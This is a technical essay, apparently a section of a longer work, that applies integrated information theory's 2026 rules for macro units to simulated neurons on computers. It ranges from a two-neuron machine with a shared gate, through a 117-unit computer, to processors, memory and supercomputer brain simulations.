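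In *Intrinsic units*, a macro unit's state is defined over a sliding window of micro updates ending at the present one, so an analyst can assess the same pair of cells at every update, even though an engineer would say that the simulated state is only meant to be read at the end of each cycle. Assessed this way, the two cells have a φs of 1.67 at one update in four and zero at the other three. The critic has to explain why the update with the nonzero value is the one that matters, or else accept that the integration comes and goes with the phase counter. The 117-unit computer presumably has a similar problem, since its buffers hold the next state before the registers receive it.

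The program has to be treated as part of the background, because it affects the registers without being affected by them, and including it in the system would reduce φs to zero. IIT allows background units to help determine how a system behaves, and brains also depend on conditions outside any complex they contain. But in a simulated brain, the background would include the stored list of which neurons connect to which. IIT's proponents can fairly ask whether the registers have the brain's causal structure themselves or depend on the list for it. If the simulated brain learns, its activity also changes the stored connections, so the critic can no longer treat them as a fixed program that the neurons never affect.

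Each gate of PQRS is on or off, so one bit can store its state. A detailed brain simulation stores a neuron's voltage as a number with many bits, and the critic has to map that number's values to two states. The obvious mapping is "on" if the neuron is firing and "off" otherwise, but this discards information about how close a silent neuron is to firing.

Suppose the stored voltage has 256 levels, from 0 to 255, and the neuron fires at level 200 or above. "Off" covers the 200 levels below that. If a signal from another neuron raises the voltage by 10, a silent neuron will fire only if it was already in the top 10 of those levels. IIT's procedure for setting a macro unit to "off" gives every level equal weight, so the chance of firing in the macro table would be 10 in 200, or 5%. In a running simulation whose silent neurons usually sit just below the threshold, the same signal would make them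 fire much more often.

The critic could make every bit a unit instead, but then the units would be binary digits of a voltage, and a brain has no such parts. IIT applies the two-state rule to real neurons too, so an analyst who treats them as macro units must also average over many fine-grained states. In the brain these are states of ion channels and other molecules, while in the computer they are strings of bits, so there is no reason to expect the two averages to agree. The match between the tables follows from the way the computer works in the case of PQRS, but the critic would have to demonstrate it for a realistic brain simulation.

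## Testing whether the simulated neurons count as units

The four data registers of the 117-unit computer, read at every eighth update, have the same transition table as PQRS, the system the computer simulates. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives PQRS a Φ of 391.25 ibits, the unit in which IIT measures intrinsic information, whereas no complex among the computer's gates has more than 6. The matching table is relevant to consciousness under IIT only if the registers count as units. In that case, their cause-effect structure also has a Φ of 391.25, and the critic only has to show that they form a complex.

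### Five conditions on a macro unit

The conditions come from *Intrinsic units*, which Marshall and colleagues published in April 2026:

1. A macro unit has exactly two states.
2. Its constituents together have a φs above zero.
3. Its constituents are maximally irreducible within, meaning that they have a higher φs together than any other valid system an analyst could make from the same parts, at the same or a finer time step.
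4. No micro unit belongs to more than one macro unit.
5. No background unit carries the effects of more than one macro unit, or carries the effects of one while being a constituent of another.

The two-state rule keeps causal power from hiding inside a unit, where cuts between units would never reach it.

The requirement that φs be above zero stops an analyst from grouping unconnected parts into a unit. Marshall and colleagues illustrate this with four units in a square. Each has a 5% chance of coming on, which rises by 5 percentage points if it is already on and by 60 if the unit beside it is on. Units above and below each other are not connected. Grouping each top unit with the one below it would produce two coarse units that interact strongly, but each vertical pair has a φs of zero, so the rules do not allow the grouping.

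A weak connection does not make a pair of units a valid macro unit. If a unit's chance of coming on rises by 1 percentage point when its vertical neighbour is on, the pair's φs is 0.005. Each member alone has a φs of 0.024, so the pair is not maximally irreducible within. If the increase is 25 percentage points, the pair has a higher φs than either member. The analyst may then treat each vertical pair as a macro unit and ask whether the two macro units form a complex.

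A macro unit must have a higher φs than any system inside it, whereas a complex must have a higher φs than every system that overlaps it. In the black-boxing example described earlier, each of the two mirror-image halves has a φs of 0.030, while a set of four units drawn from both halves has 0.135. The halves can still be macro units, because that set includes units outside each half. Marshall and colleagues explain that the requirement to maximise φs applies to the system as a whole, so its units should have whatever borders achieve that.

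Checking whether a unit is "maximally irreducible within" requires a recursive search. Every micro unit is acceptable at the start, even if its own φs is zero, as it is for each of the two AND-like units. The analyst looks for sets of micro units that could form macro units, then for systems that include those macro units, then for still larger macro units, until no new ones appear.

The two rules against sharing prevent the same causal power from being counted twice. They apply only within a single complex, so separate complexes may depend on the same background even though two units of one complex may not. Marshall and colleagues also infer that when several units jointly affect another, their effects have to combine inside a unit and not in the background. This requirement matters a great deal for computers.

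### Removing borrowed influence

Even for units that meet these conditions, the analyst may not simply use the table that an experimenter would read off the machine. That table can credit a unit with influence that it borrows from elsewhere. One unit might affect another by way of a third unit's parts, in which case those parts would count twice, once as the third unit's own and once as carriers for the first. Or one background element might carry the effects of two units. Marshall and colleagues correct for both in a four-step calculation:

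1. Replace the borrowed influence with noise.
2. Multiply the corrected probabilities, update by update, to get the probability of each sequence of fine-grained states over the macro unit's whole time span.
3. Start the background in its present state and let it change from there. (For causes, weight each possible past state of the background by how well it accounts for the present.)
4. Translate the sequences into macro states, giving equal weight to every sequence that counts as the same state, and combine the results for all the units into one table.

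The background enters after the second step because it must be free to change during the macro update. It enters before the fourth step because background elements are not units of the system and have no macro states within it.

The analyst carries out the noising step separately for each unit whose next state is in question, called the receiving unit here. How an element behaves in that calculation depends on its role:

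| Element | What it still responds to |
|---|---|
| A constituent of the receiving unit | Everything that normally affects it |
| A constituent of any other unit | Nothing |
| A background element that belongs to a unit | That unit's constituents and its other background elements |
| A background element that belongs to no unit | Nothing |

An element that responds to nothing takes each of its states with a fixed probability, equal to that state's average probability over all the states the machine could have been in. For a gate or a memory cell that copies a value, each state has probability one half.

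### One gate for two neurons

The two-neuron machine, in which a single gate copies each neuron's state to the other in turn, is small enough to test by hand using these steps. The results below come from applying equations 26 to 40 of *Intrinsic units* to that machine and do not appear in the paper.

Suppose that X has one constituent, the memory cell X′, that Y has one, Y′, and that the analyst reads both over the four updates of a cycle. The gate, the buffer and the phase counter are in the background, and the analyst has to assign each of them to a neuron. Suppose the analyst assigns all three to Y.

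X's next state depends on the signal from Y′. The gate reads Y′ at the first update and responds as usual because it belongs to Y. The buffer stores the result, and X′ takes it at the end of the cycle. X therefore copies Y with probability 0.95, as it did before the correction.

To find Y's next state, the gate would have to read X′ at the third update. But a gate that belongs to Y responds only to Y′ and to Y's other background elements, so noise takes the place of X′. The gate comes on with probability 0.5, and Y′ takes that value:

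| State now | Chance that X is on next | Chance that Y is on next |
|---|---|---|
| X off, Y off | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| X on, Y off | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| X off, Y on | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| X on, Y on | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Influence now runs only from Y to X, so cutting the connection from X to Y changes nothing and φs is zero. With the uncorrected table, φs was 1.67.

If the gate, buffer and counter belong to X instead, the published equations remove both influences. Y can no longer affect X because the gate does not respond to Y′. X cannot affect Y because X′ has to hold its value for two updates before the gate reads it. When Y is the receiving unit, X′ is a constituent of another unit and responds to nothing, including its own previous state, so either value is equally likely by the time the gate reads it.

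Marshall and colleagues use the noising step to stop one unit's parts from carrying another unit's effects. That reason doesn't cover this part of the result, because X′ is only storing its own value. If they amended the equation so that cells could keep their values, X's influence on Y would return, but Y's influence on X would still be missing and φs would still be zero.

Making the gate a constituent does not help. Suppose the gate is a constituent of X, and the buffer and counter are X's background. When X is the receiving unit, the gate responds to Y′, so X again copies Y. When Y is the receiving unit, the gate is part of another unit and puts out noise. If the gate is instead a constituent of Y, then Y cannot affect X, and X can affect Y only under the amended equation. The gate can carry influence out of the neuron it belongs to when it is background, and into that neuron when it is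 a constituent. Two neurons that affect each other through one gate would need it to carry influence in both directions.

A unit made of a cell and the gate would also fail, because its φs would not be above zero. X′ affects the gate, but the gate affects X′ only through the buffer. Y′ and the gate affect each other directly, but at different points in the cycle, and φs for a set of micro units covers only a single update in each direction. Reading the gate over a longer period would not solve this. The gate would then have to qualify as a macro unit by itself, and its φs is zero because its next state does not depend on its present one.

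### A gate for each connection

Suppose the machine has two gates, one that reads X′ and feeds Y′ and one that reads Y′ and feeds X′. Each is correct with probability 0.95, as before. Both can work at every update, so the machine needs no buffer or phase counter, and a simulated step takes two updates instead of four.

X can include the gate that reads X′, and Y can include the gate that reads Y′. When X is the receiving unit, the gate that reads Y′ still responds to Y′, and X′ takes the gate's output one update later. X therefore copies Y with probability 0.95, and by the same reasoning Y copies X with the same probability. This grouping restores all eight entries of the original table and the φs of 1.67. The table is also the same at every update, so the critic no longer has to explain why the start of a cycle is the moment that matters.

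The cells still have to qualify as units, and as described so far they don't. Each cell takes whatever value its gate supplies, so its own previous state makes no difference and its φs is zero. The cells in the shared-gate machine keep their own values for much of the cycle, and for part of it each has a φs of 1 on the 2023 definition. But the pair has the right table only at the start of the cycle, when each cell has just taken a new value from outside. Its previous state then has no effect on its present one, so its φs is zero.

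A small change fixes this in the machine with two gates. Suppose that when a cell's old value differs from the gate's output, the cell keeps the old value one time in a hundred. With every unit off, each cell then has a φs of about 0.004. Reading a cell over two updates weakens its slight influence on itself, so no valid system within the unit has a higher φs. The entries in the pair's table change by at most 0.01, and the pair's φs is still about 1.6. A similar change to the shared-gate machine would also raise its cells' φs above zero, but it would not restore the influence that the noising step removes, so the shared gate is the remaining obstacle under these rules.

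Separate gates are enough in this machine because each gate reads only one neuron. Suppose instead that X comes on only when neurons Y and Z are both on, and that a noiseless gate in the background computes this. The gate can belong to Y or Z, but not both. If it belongs to Y, noise replaces Z, so X comes on half the time when Y is on and never when Y is off, and Z has no effect on X.

Both influences are kept only if the gate is a constituent of X, so X's parts need some feedback among themselves to have a φs above zero. A machine that met the conditions would therefore need a separate circuit for each neuron to combine its inputs, and the neuron's stored state would have to affect that circuit in return. Such a machine would be much more like a physical network of neurons than a processor running a program.

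### Shared parts in the 117-unit computer

The 117-unit computer shares far more than one gate. All four data registers depend on the same multiplexer, stored program, clock and frequency dividers.

The stored program never changes during the simulation, but each of its bits persists only because its next state depends on its present one. If the program belongs to no unit, the noising step removes that dependence, and after one update the program is replaced by random bits. If the clock belongs to no unit, it likewise loses its place in the cycle. So the program and the clock have to belong to one of the registers, and any part of the multiplexer that belongs to a different register will receive noise from them.

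If the analyst assigns everything in the background to P′, the multiplexer responds to P′, the program and the clock, but not to Q′, R′ or S′. At most, P can affect the other three registers, and they cannot affect P or one another, so every group of two or more registers has a φs of zero. The same is true if the analyst assigns the background to any of the other registers.

A critic could try dividing the multiplexer's gates among the four registers. Some gates may read only one register, and each of these could belong to the register it reads. But in WXYZ, the target that follows Rule 110, each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its neighbours. A data register only stores the result, so the computer must combine those states first. If the critic leaves the combining gates in the background, the rules keep at most one register's contribution. If the critic makes them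 constituents of a register's unit, each register needs its own set, but the registers in this computer share one multiplexer.

This argument rests on the list of parts and what each one does, not on a calculation for all 117 units. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall and colleagues refer readers to *Intrinsic units* for details on why coarse descriptions of the computer fail. The examples in the main text of *Intrinsic units* are networks of two, four and eight units, none of which is a computer. The argument from shared parts fits Marshall and colleagues' remarks about bottlenecks and misaligned units, but a published calculation for the registers would be better evidence.

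### What changed from the 2018 rules

*Intrinsic units* replaced the rules that *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* set out in 2018. Under those rules, a black box needed at least one input, one output and two states. Each element inside it had to contribute to its output, and no element could belong to two boxes. The rules tested integration only for the whole system, by cutting between its micro elements, even when those cuts went through a box. They did not require the elements of a box to have a φs above zero by themselves.

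Marshall and colleagues moved the cuts from inside macro units to the borders between them because they thought cutting inside the units was inconsistent. If a system exists from its own perspective as a set of macro units, cuts to the parts inside those units test something that does not exist from that perspective. But cuts at the borders miss any macro unit whose parts do not affect each other, which cuts inside the units had exposed. The conditions on each unit's φs are now used to identify such units.

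The older rules already excluded effects that passed through a third box and signals that left a box other than through its output. But they held the background fixed, whereas *Intrinsic units* lets it change as long as each background element carries the effects of at most one unit.

The two-neuron machine with a shared gate also fails under the 2018 rules. If the phase counter is outside the boxes, it is frozen, and the machine never gets past one stage of its cycle. If the counter is inside a box, it affects the rest of the system but nothing affects it in return, so Φ is zero. The 2018 paper gives a biological example, a model of the yeast cell cycle in which an element called SK triggers cell division but receives no feedback from the other eight elements. Any system that includes SK has a Φ of zero. The clock in the 117-unit computer also makes Φ zero if it is inside a box. If it is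 outside the boxes and frozen while the registers are closed, the registers never take in a new value.

The machine with two gates passes under the older rules. An analyst can group each cell with the gate that feeds it and read the groups over two updates. The two cells and two gates form a ring, so every way of dividing them cuts some influence, and Φ is above zero. The older rules don't require the cells to have any tendency to keep their old values, while the newer rules require a small amount of this self-influence. Both versions therefore reject the shared-gate machine and accept the two-gate machine if its cells have that self-influence.

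The versions give different results for other circuits. The first example in the 2018 paper has three XOR gates, which come on when exactly one of their two inputs is on. Each gets its inputs through two COPY gates that delay the signal by one update. Putting each XOR gate in a box with its two COPY gates raises Φ from 0.25 to 1.875. But signals inside each box run only from the COPY gates to the XOR gate, so the constituents have a φs of zero and the 2026 conditions rule out the box. An XOR gate read alone over two updates also fails, because its next state does not depend on its present one. The halves in the newer black-boxing example pass because one of the units in each half weakly affects the units that receive the incoming signal.

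### Whether the rules target computers

A critic could reasonably complain that IIT's proponents made these changes to exclude computers. Tononi and Koch argued in 2014 that a simulated brain would have almost no experience, four years before the black-boxing rules and twelve years before the present ones. The 2026 conditions don't count a block of logic as a unit if signals only run forward through it, and they stop a shared circuit from carrying the influence of more than one of the units that use it. Engineers routinely build both forward-only logic and shared circuits.

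The history only partly supports this complaint. The 2018 rules already gave a Φ of zero to systems like the shared-gate machine, so the proponents did not need new rules to get that result. One of the changes also helps the critic. The newer rules no longer freeze the background, and if they did, the machine with two gates could not pass with its gates left outside its units. Someone who only wanted to exclude computers would have had no reason to make that change.

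Brains must meet the same conditions and could fail them. The 2018 paper sketches a neuron as synapses that pass signals to a cell body, which passes them on to the base of the axon. With only those forward connections, the neuron would have a φs of zero and could not be a macro unit. Real neurons have far more internal feedback than this, so they may well pass. But Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that in practice no one can identify a brain's units from a complete micro-level table, and that the principles can at most help identify likely candidates. IIT's proponents therefore have not shown that neurons pass the test they use against simulated neurons.

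They mainly reply that the rules follow from not counting one cause twice. The 2018 paper supports the ban on overlapping units by pointing out that theorists of computation need a similar one, because without it every open physical system could be said to carry out any computation. The square of four units also gives a good reason, independent of computers, to require some integration inside each unit. But an analyst can prevent arbitrary descriptions without banning shared circuits. Kanai and Ma do so partly by requiring the match between brain and computer to hold under interventions, and the registers meet that requirement.

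The argument against double counting is strongest when an element carries two units' influence at the same moment. If one gate combines signals from Y and Z, the analyst cannot attribute its whole output to each of them. The argument is weaker under time-multiplexing, where an element carries different units' influence at different times. The shared gate in the two-neuron machine carries Y's influence at the first update and X's at the third, so an analyst who counted each reading separately would count neither twice.

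If the background could belong to Y for the first half of each cycle and to X for the second half, and if cells could keep their own values while they waited, the noising step would leave both influences in place and the full table would return. *Intrinsic units* does not allow this, because it treats background elements as part of a macro unit's definition and keeps the unit's constituents the same throughout its update. One argument for that rule is that IIT requires a unit to have a definite border, and a unit whose parts changed every few microseconds would hardly have one. This argument relies on exclusion, so it needs a separate defence from the one given for the claim that causes should count only once.

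## Ruling the other grains in or out

The four data registers do not qualify as units under the 2026 rules, but they are only one way to divide the 117-unit computer. Some other grouping of its gates, measured over a different number of updates, might meet every condition and form a large complex. IIT's proponents need an argument that covers all the groupings at once to rule this out.

### The size of the search

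The number of mappings that Marshall and colleagues allow for one macro unit, 2^(2^(nτ)) − 2 for n constituents and τ updates, grows very quickly:

| Constituents | Updates | Possible mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 65,534 |
| 4 | 2 | about 10⁷⁷ |

These figures are for a single macro unit whose constituents the analyst has already chosen. The 117-unit computer has about 7.4 million possible sets of four units. The analyst must also assign each background element to one of the macro units or to none. With the four registers as macro units and 113 elements left over, there are 5¹¹³, or about 10⁷⁹, possible assignments. The rules also set no upper limit on the number of updates, so there are infinitely many candidates.

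Most candidates would fail early, because their constituents have a φs of zero or contain a smaller system with a higher φs. Building in stages also saves work. Grouping four micro units into two pairs and then grouping the pairs leaves at most 14 × 14 × 14 = 2,744 combinations of mappings to try, instead of 65,534. Marshall and colleagues conjecture that large complexes may depend on such hierarchies. However, they tested every mapping for only one of their three main examples, the AND-like pair.

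Showing that no grain of the computer recovers the brain's integrated information requires an argument from the computer's structure that rules out whole classes of grains at once, because nobody can test them all.

Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, gives an argument of this type for a ring of on-off units. Each unit comes on when an odd number of units are on among itself and its next two neighbours clockwise. On the 2023 definition, the whole ring has a φs of at least 4, and every smaller set of its units has a φs below 4. The proof covers every state of every ring with eight or more units, unless the number of units is a multiple of three.

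A ring of forty units has about a trillion smaller sets, and every one of them has a gap. The analyst can make a cut that starts at the gap and disturbs only one unit, so the φs of a set of k units is at most 4k/(k + 1). The whole ring has no gap, and the cut that counts as its weakest disturbs at least four units. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the argument.

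Mayeux concludes that the ring meets all of IIT's requirements, including exclusion. But the proof shows only that the ring has a higher φs than competing sets of single units over single updates. Under the 2026 rules, some coarse description of the ring could have a still higher φs, so the ring does not yet qualify as a complex.

### The case against coarser grains in the 117-unit computer

Marshall and colleagues have two reasons for thinking that coarse-graining the computer would not recover the brain's integrated information: the computer's intrinsic units do not correspond to its function, and its bottlenecks rule out a complex with a high Φ. Their published case against coarser grains is mainly an argument, whereas the gate-level result rests on a calculation. Neither their 2025 research proposal, *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, nor the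 main text of *Intrinsic units* gives a φs for any coarse description of the computer, and the figures they report from Findlay and colleagues are for single gates. The proposal also lists the search for the right grain among the calculations that need faster methods.

If the computer's intrinsic units don't correspond to the simulated gates, the computer cannot have the structure of PQRS, though it could still contain a large complex with some unrelated experience. But if bottlenecks rule out a high Φ at every grain, the computer cannot have a rich experience of any kind.

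Asking where the multiplexer belongs gives an argument for the misalignment that doesn't require a search. Suppose a description keeps the four simulated gates in four separate macro units. Leaving the multiplexer in the background or dividing it among the registers fails, as the test of the registers showed. The remaining option is to put it inside a single macro unit, either a register's or its own, which has only two states. The other registers can then affect one another only through that unit, one bit at a time, whereas P, Q, R and S affect one another directly.

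None of these placements restores the transition table of PQRS. An analyst could instead group the multiplexer and all four registers into one macro unit, but a single two-state unit has at most one distinction, while PQRS can have fifteen.

This is a sketch and not a proof like Mayeux's. It covers only descriptions that keep the simulated gates apart, and it puts no limit on the φs of descriptions that divide the machine differently. To support the claim about bottlenecks at every grain, someone would have to show that every large admissible system has a weak point where a cut loses little, as Mayeux did for the smaller sets in the ring. Cuts run between macro units, so although a machine with one narrow channel seems a good place to find such weak points, a description that puts the channel inside a unit protects it from being cut. The proponents would then have to rely on the conditions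 for macro units, above all the two-state rule, to limit what the unit can do.

### How the grains compete

Suppose the proponents are wrong, and some coarse system in the computer meets all the conditions. Exclusion doesn't favour fine grains over coarse ones, so if the coarse system has a higher φs than every admissible system that overlaps it, it is the complex, and the small gate-level complexes it overlaps are not conscious.

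Two systems overlap in this sense only if they share a constituent, not if they merely share background. If the four registers counted as units, they would compete with at most four of the computer's 24 gate-level complexes, since complexes cannot overlap and each register can belong to only one. A complex made up entirely of clock parts would remain a separate entity even if the system of registers won.

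*Intrinsic units* uses φs alone to choose between candidates, without unfolding their cause-effect structures. Comparing the Φ of PQRS, 391.25, with the fragments' maximum of 6 therefore doesn't decide this contest. *Integrated information theory* (2026), an overview of the theory, does describe the grain that matters as the one that maximises both φs and Φ, but the two quantities can be very different. When all its units are on, Mayeux's ring of twenty has a Φ of more than 26 million. The proof guarantees it a φs of only 4, while the limit for a set of nineteen of its units is 3.8.

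A register that holds its bit has a φs of 1 under the 2023 definition. A brain-like system of registers would need a higher φs than that and than every other system overlapping it. The two memory cells in the two-neuron machine would have a φs of 1.67 as a pair if the shared gate did not disqualify them. Nobody has calculated φs for a brain. But if it is as high as IIT's proponents suppose, an admissible system with the same φs would easily exceed the φs of fragments made of a few gates.

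A critic needs only one admissible coarse system with a higher φs to show that the gate-level complexes it overlaps are not conscious. Showing that the coarse system is itself conscious is much harder, because the critic must rule out every other overlapping system, the same endless list that proponents face. A proponent can rule out the coarse system by finding one overlapping system with a φs at least as high.

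Exclusion does not push the maximum down to individual feed-forward gates, because a gate whose next state doesn't depend on its present one has a φs of zero by itself and so cannot be a maximum. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether electrically charged gas and dust can meet the physical preconditions for life, argues that exclusion does have this effect. But the complex in PQRS contains all four of its gates, and Mayeux's rings have a higher φs than any of their parts, however large the rings grow. In the black-boxing example in *Intrinsic units*, the coarse description has about eight times the φs of the best fine-grained one. If a computer does break up into tiny complexes, its wiring and the conditions on macro units are the reason, since exclusion only selects the maxima from the systems that remain.

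### Machines without alternatives

The figures used to compare the grains all follow the 2023 definition of φs. Under the revision by Mayner and colleagues, a deterministic system scores zero, which creates a separate obstacle for digital machines.

Mayner and colleagues begin with a single unit that always copies its own state. An experimenter can switch it off and see that it stays off. But if the unit is on and nobody intervenes, it has only one possible future, so they conclude that it cannot make a difference to itself. To make a difference to itself, a system must therefore have more than one possible future and favour one of them.

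For a unit that keeps its state with probability p, these requirements make φs the smaller of two quantities:

- p × log₂(2p), which measures how strongly the unit favours its next state
- −log₂ p, which measures how far it leaves the alternative open

As the unit becomes more reliable, the first quantity rises and the second falls. They meet at p = 0.744, where φs reaches its maximum of 0.427. In larger systems, φs peaks at a higher level of uncertainty. For n units that enter a favoured joint state with probability p and are equally likely to enter any of the others, the first quantity becomes p × log₂(2ⁿp). With ten units, the two quantities meet at p = 0.25, where φs peaks at 2.

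Chip makers aim for the opposite, and they often add error correction for the rare cases when an output doesn't follow from the inputs.

One can question the reasoning behind the new requirement. IIT defines cause-effect power by intervention, and Marshall and colleagues hold that inactive neurons still contribute to consciousness as long as they could fire. Someone could likewise switch off a copying unit that is on. The proponents can answer that a real neuron sometimes fires unprompted, whereas an ideal gate always follows its rule. But it is not obvious why a system should need chance, and not just the capacity to respond differently, to make a difference to itself.

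If one accepts the requirement, a perfectly deterministic machine has no complex at any grain, whatever its wiring, and showing this does not require a search through the grains. Every set of micro units in such a machine has a φs of zero. A macro unit needs constituents whose φs is above zero, and Mayner and colleagues use the revised φs when they test candidate units. No set of micro units can therefore form a macro unit, and without a first layer of macro units, larger ones cannot be built. This applies to PQRS, and it would apply to a silicon brain with exactly our wiring if its parts were perfectly deterministic.

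### Whether coarse states can bring chance back

The general negative result no longer holds if the machine has any physical randomness, and every real chip has some. Mayner and colleagues say that coarse states can have a rich repertoire "even when the underlying micro dynamics are nearly deterministic". One reason is that many fine-grained states grouped into the same coarse state can lead to different coarse states.

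A ring of four gates shows how strong this effect can be. It is not one of their examples, but their formulas and the rules in *Intrinsic units* apply to it directly. Three of the gates each copy the gate before them, and the fourth outputs the opposite of the gate before it. Each gate errs with a tiny probability ε. Without errors, the ring's 16 states form two cycles of eight.

We can define a macro unit that is off during four successive states of each cycle and on during the other four. Of the eight fine-grained states that count as "off", six lead to another "off" state and two lead to an "on" state. Setting the unit to "off" means weighting all eight equally, so the unit stays off with probability 0.75. Its φs is then about 0.415, close to the maximum of 0.427 for a unit that copies itself. Described gate by gate, the ring has a φs of only about 5.8ε.

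The macro unit is valid because the four gates form a loop and no smaller set of them does. But if ε is exactly zero, the gates have a φs of zero and the unit is not valid. Even the slightest noise therefore raises φs from zero at every grain to nearly the maximum for a self-copying unit. A theory that identifies φs with existence as one thing should be able to explain this jump.

Pooling states does not always add randomness. It makes the AND-like pair more predictable, and it has no effect on the register description of PQRS, where the registers stay as deterministic as the gates. Each register has a single bit, and each macro state corresponds to one value of that bit, so there are no fine-grained differences to average over.

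If a simulated neuron's voltage is stored in eight bits of ordinary memory, those bits cannot form a macro unit. They do not affect one another while the memory holds them, so together they have a φs of zero. The neuron would need its own circuit, in which those bits interacted. This grain otherwise looks more promising, since averaging over the voltage's "off" levels can turn a fixed rule into a chance of firing.

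Hardware errors are a weaker source of alternatives. Suppose a billion simulated neurons each occupy one memory cell, and each cell has an independent one in 10¹⁵ chance of error on each pass. The chance of an error somewhere in the next state is then one in a million, and the φs of the whole system cannot exceed about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. That is tiny, but IIT requires only that φs be above zero and higher than that of any overlapping system. The limit for a single cell would be a billion times lower. If the cells qualified as units, near-determinism would not by itself stop them from forming a complex, because it would limit the φs of smaller overlapping systems even more.

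### Whether simulated randomness counts

A brain simulation could include a physical noise source, such as a circuit that amplifies the random motion of electrons. Its output would count as a source of alternatives, like other fluctuations in the background. The noising step would leave the source unchanged because its output doesn't depend on the rest of the machine.

Most simulations instead use a pseudo-random generator, whose seed determines its outputs. But if the generator is in the background and belongs to no macro unit, the noising step treats its outputs after the first update as coin-flips. Any neuron that uses those outputs later in the macro update will then have probabilities in its corrected table, even though the machine behaves deterministically.

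On a literal reading of the equations, then, simulated randomness could count. Marshall and colleagues introduced the noising step to prevent double counting and would probably not accept the noise it adds as the machine's own indeterminism. If they don't, the procedure needs a way to distinguish chance in the machine from chance the analyst added. They also could not test this properly on deterministic examples like PQRS, where the revised measure gives zero at the start.

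A critic might try to include the generator in each neuron's macro unit, so that the analyst would average over its possible seeds. This fails in the usual design because influence runs only from the generator to the neuron, which gives the combined unit a φs of zero. For this to work, each neuron would need its own generator, and the neuron's activity would have to alter that generator's state.

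Marshall and colleagues propose comparing a noisy target with a brain-like computer. They would tune the computer until its coarse behaviour matched the target's, including the probabilities. A similar test on the 117-unit computer would provide the coarse-grained φs values that the published argument lacks.

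## Applying the test to processors, memory and brain-like chips

Unlike the 117-unit computer, the machines that researchers use for brain simulations calculate each next state by arithmetic and spread the work over thousands or millions of processors. To apply the 2026 rules to such a machine, an analyst has to find the physical parts that would make up each simulated neuron, identify which parts other neurons also use, and check whether the rules allow that grouping. Calculating φs for a machine with billions of transistors is far from feasible, so every verdict below is inferred from the hardware's design.

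### Processors and memory

In an ordinary computer, a simulated neuron's state is a few numbers in memory. To update the neuron, a processor core copies the numbers into its registers, adds the incoming signals, checks whether the neuron should fire and writes the result back. Then it does the same for the next neuron. The memory cells that hold a neuron's numbers are the obvious candidates for its physical parts, but all the neurons on a core share the arithmetic unit.

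Static memory, the type in registers and caches, holds each bit in a loop of two inverters, each of which takes the opposite of the other's state. Such a pair has a φs of 2 on the 2023 definition, and neither inverter has a φs above zero alone, so a static memory cell easily qualifies as a macro unit. But each cell stores only one bit, and the bits that encode a stored voltage do not form a unit together.

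Main memory does worse because its cells usually depend on a shared circuit even to keep their own values. Each of these cells stores a bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. Reading the cell drains the charge, so an amplifier has to detect the value and write it back. The amplifier must also refresh the cell many times a second because the charge leaks away. One amplifier serves hundreds of cells. If the analyst assigns it to one neuron, the noising step cuts it off from every other neuron's cells, and those cells receive random bits at the next read or refresh.

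Memory cells that belong to different neurons affect one another only through the arithmetic unit, the shared address lines that select a cell, and the shared data lines that carry its value. This arrangement is a much larger version of the two-neuron machine with a single gate. Because the rule against shared parts lets the arithmetic unit belong to only one neuron, the simulated neurons on a core probably have a φs of zero as a group.

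A critic could respond by giving each neuron its own core. Under the rules, different units cannot share parts, but sharing within a unit is unlimited, so a core could update hundreds of pieces of one neuron in turn. But the core, which is itself a stored-program computer, would have to qualify as a unit. If it breaks up as the 117-unit computer does, some of its memory cells have a higher φs than the whole core, so the core is not maximally irreducible within.

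### When a neuron's state moves

Processors keep copies of recently used values in caches, small memories close to the arithmetic unit. While the newest value of a neuron's voltage is in a cache, the original cells in main memory often still hold the old one. An experimenter who flipped those cells would not affect the simulation, because the processor would later overwrite them. The same intervention would change the simulation if it came after the cache had written the value back. So there is no fixed set of cells that an experimenter can always use to intervene on the neuron.

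In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues keep a macro unit's constituents fixed throughout its update but let different constituents determine its state at different moments. A critic could therefore include in the unit every cell that the neuron's state passes through and define a mapping that reads each at the right time. However, the registers and cache cells hold other neurons' states at other times, and no cell may belong to two neurons. To identify the current copy, the mapping would also need the cache's own records, which serve all the neurons.

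Relocation is less of a problem when it is occasional, as when an operating system moves a block of memory or a simulation reassigns neurons to other processors to even out the load. The rule fixes a unit's constituents only during one update, so a move between updates need not break it. Brains also replace their molecules over time. The critic can add that Marshall and colleagues expect experience to stay the same when micro-level changes leave every macro state as it was. But this helps only if the simulated neuron is a valid unit before and after the move. In an ordinary processor, the neuron's state travels from memory to a register and back in every simulated step, so any update that covers a whole step also includes a move.

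### Neurons per processor in recent simulations

In November 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle announced that researchers had simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku (Dueweke, 2025). Within a year, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) described in *CerebroSim* a much larger simulation, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They also cite an earlier human-scale simulation, the Digital Brain, which used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, ran a simpler network on GPUs.

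| Simulation | Neurons | Hardware | Neurons per processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 145,728 nodes, about 7 million cores | About 62 per node, 1.3 per core |
| CerebroSim on LineShine | 86 billion | 11.2 million cores | About 7,700 per core |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 14,012 GPUs | About 6.1 million per GPU |
| Network run by Golosio and colleagues | 230.4 million | 1,024 GPUs | 225,000 per GPU |

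The Fugaku run comes close to one core per neuron, but its neurons are far more detailed. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told the technology news site GeekWire that the model divides each neuron into hundreds of interacting compartments. A core has to work through these compartments, though it can handle a few values at once. The *Publication* page for Neulite, the simulation software, mentions vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers together.

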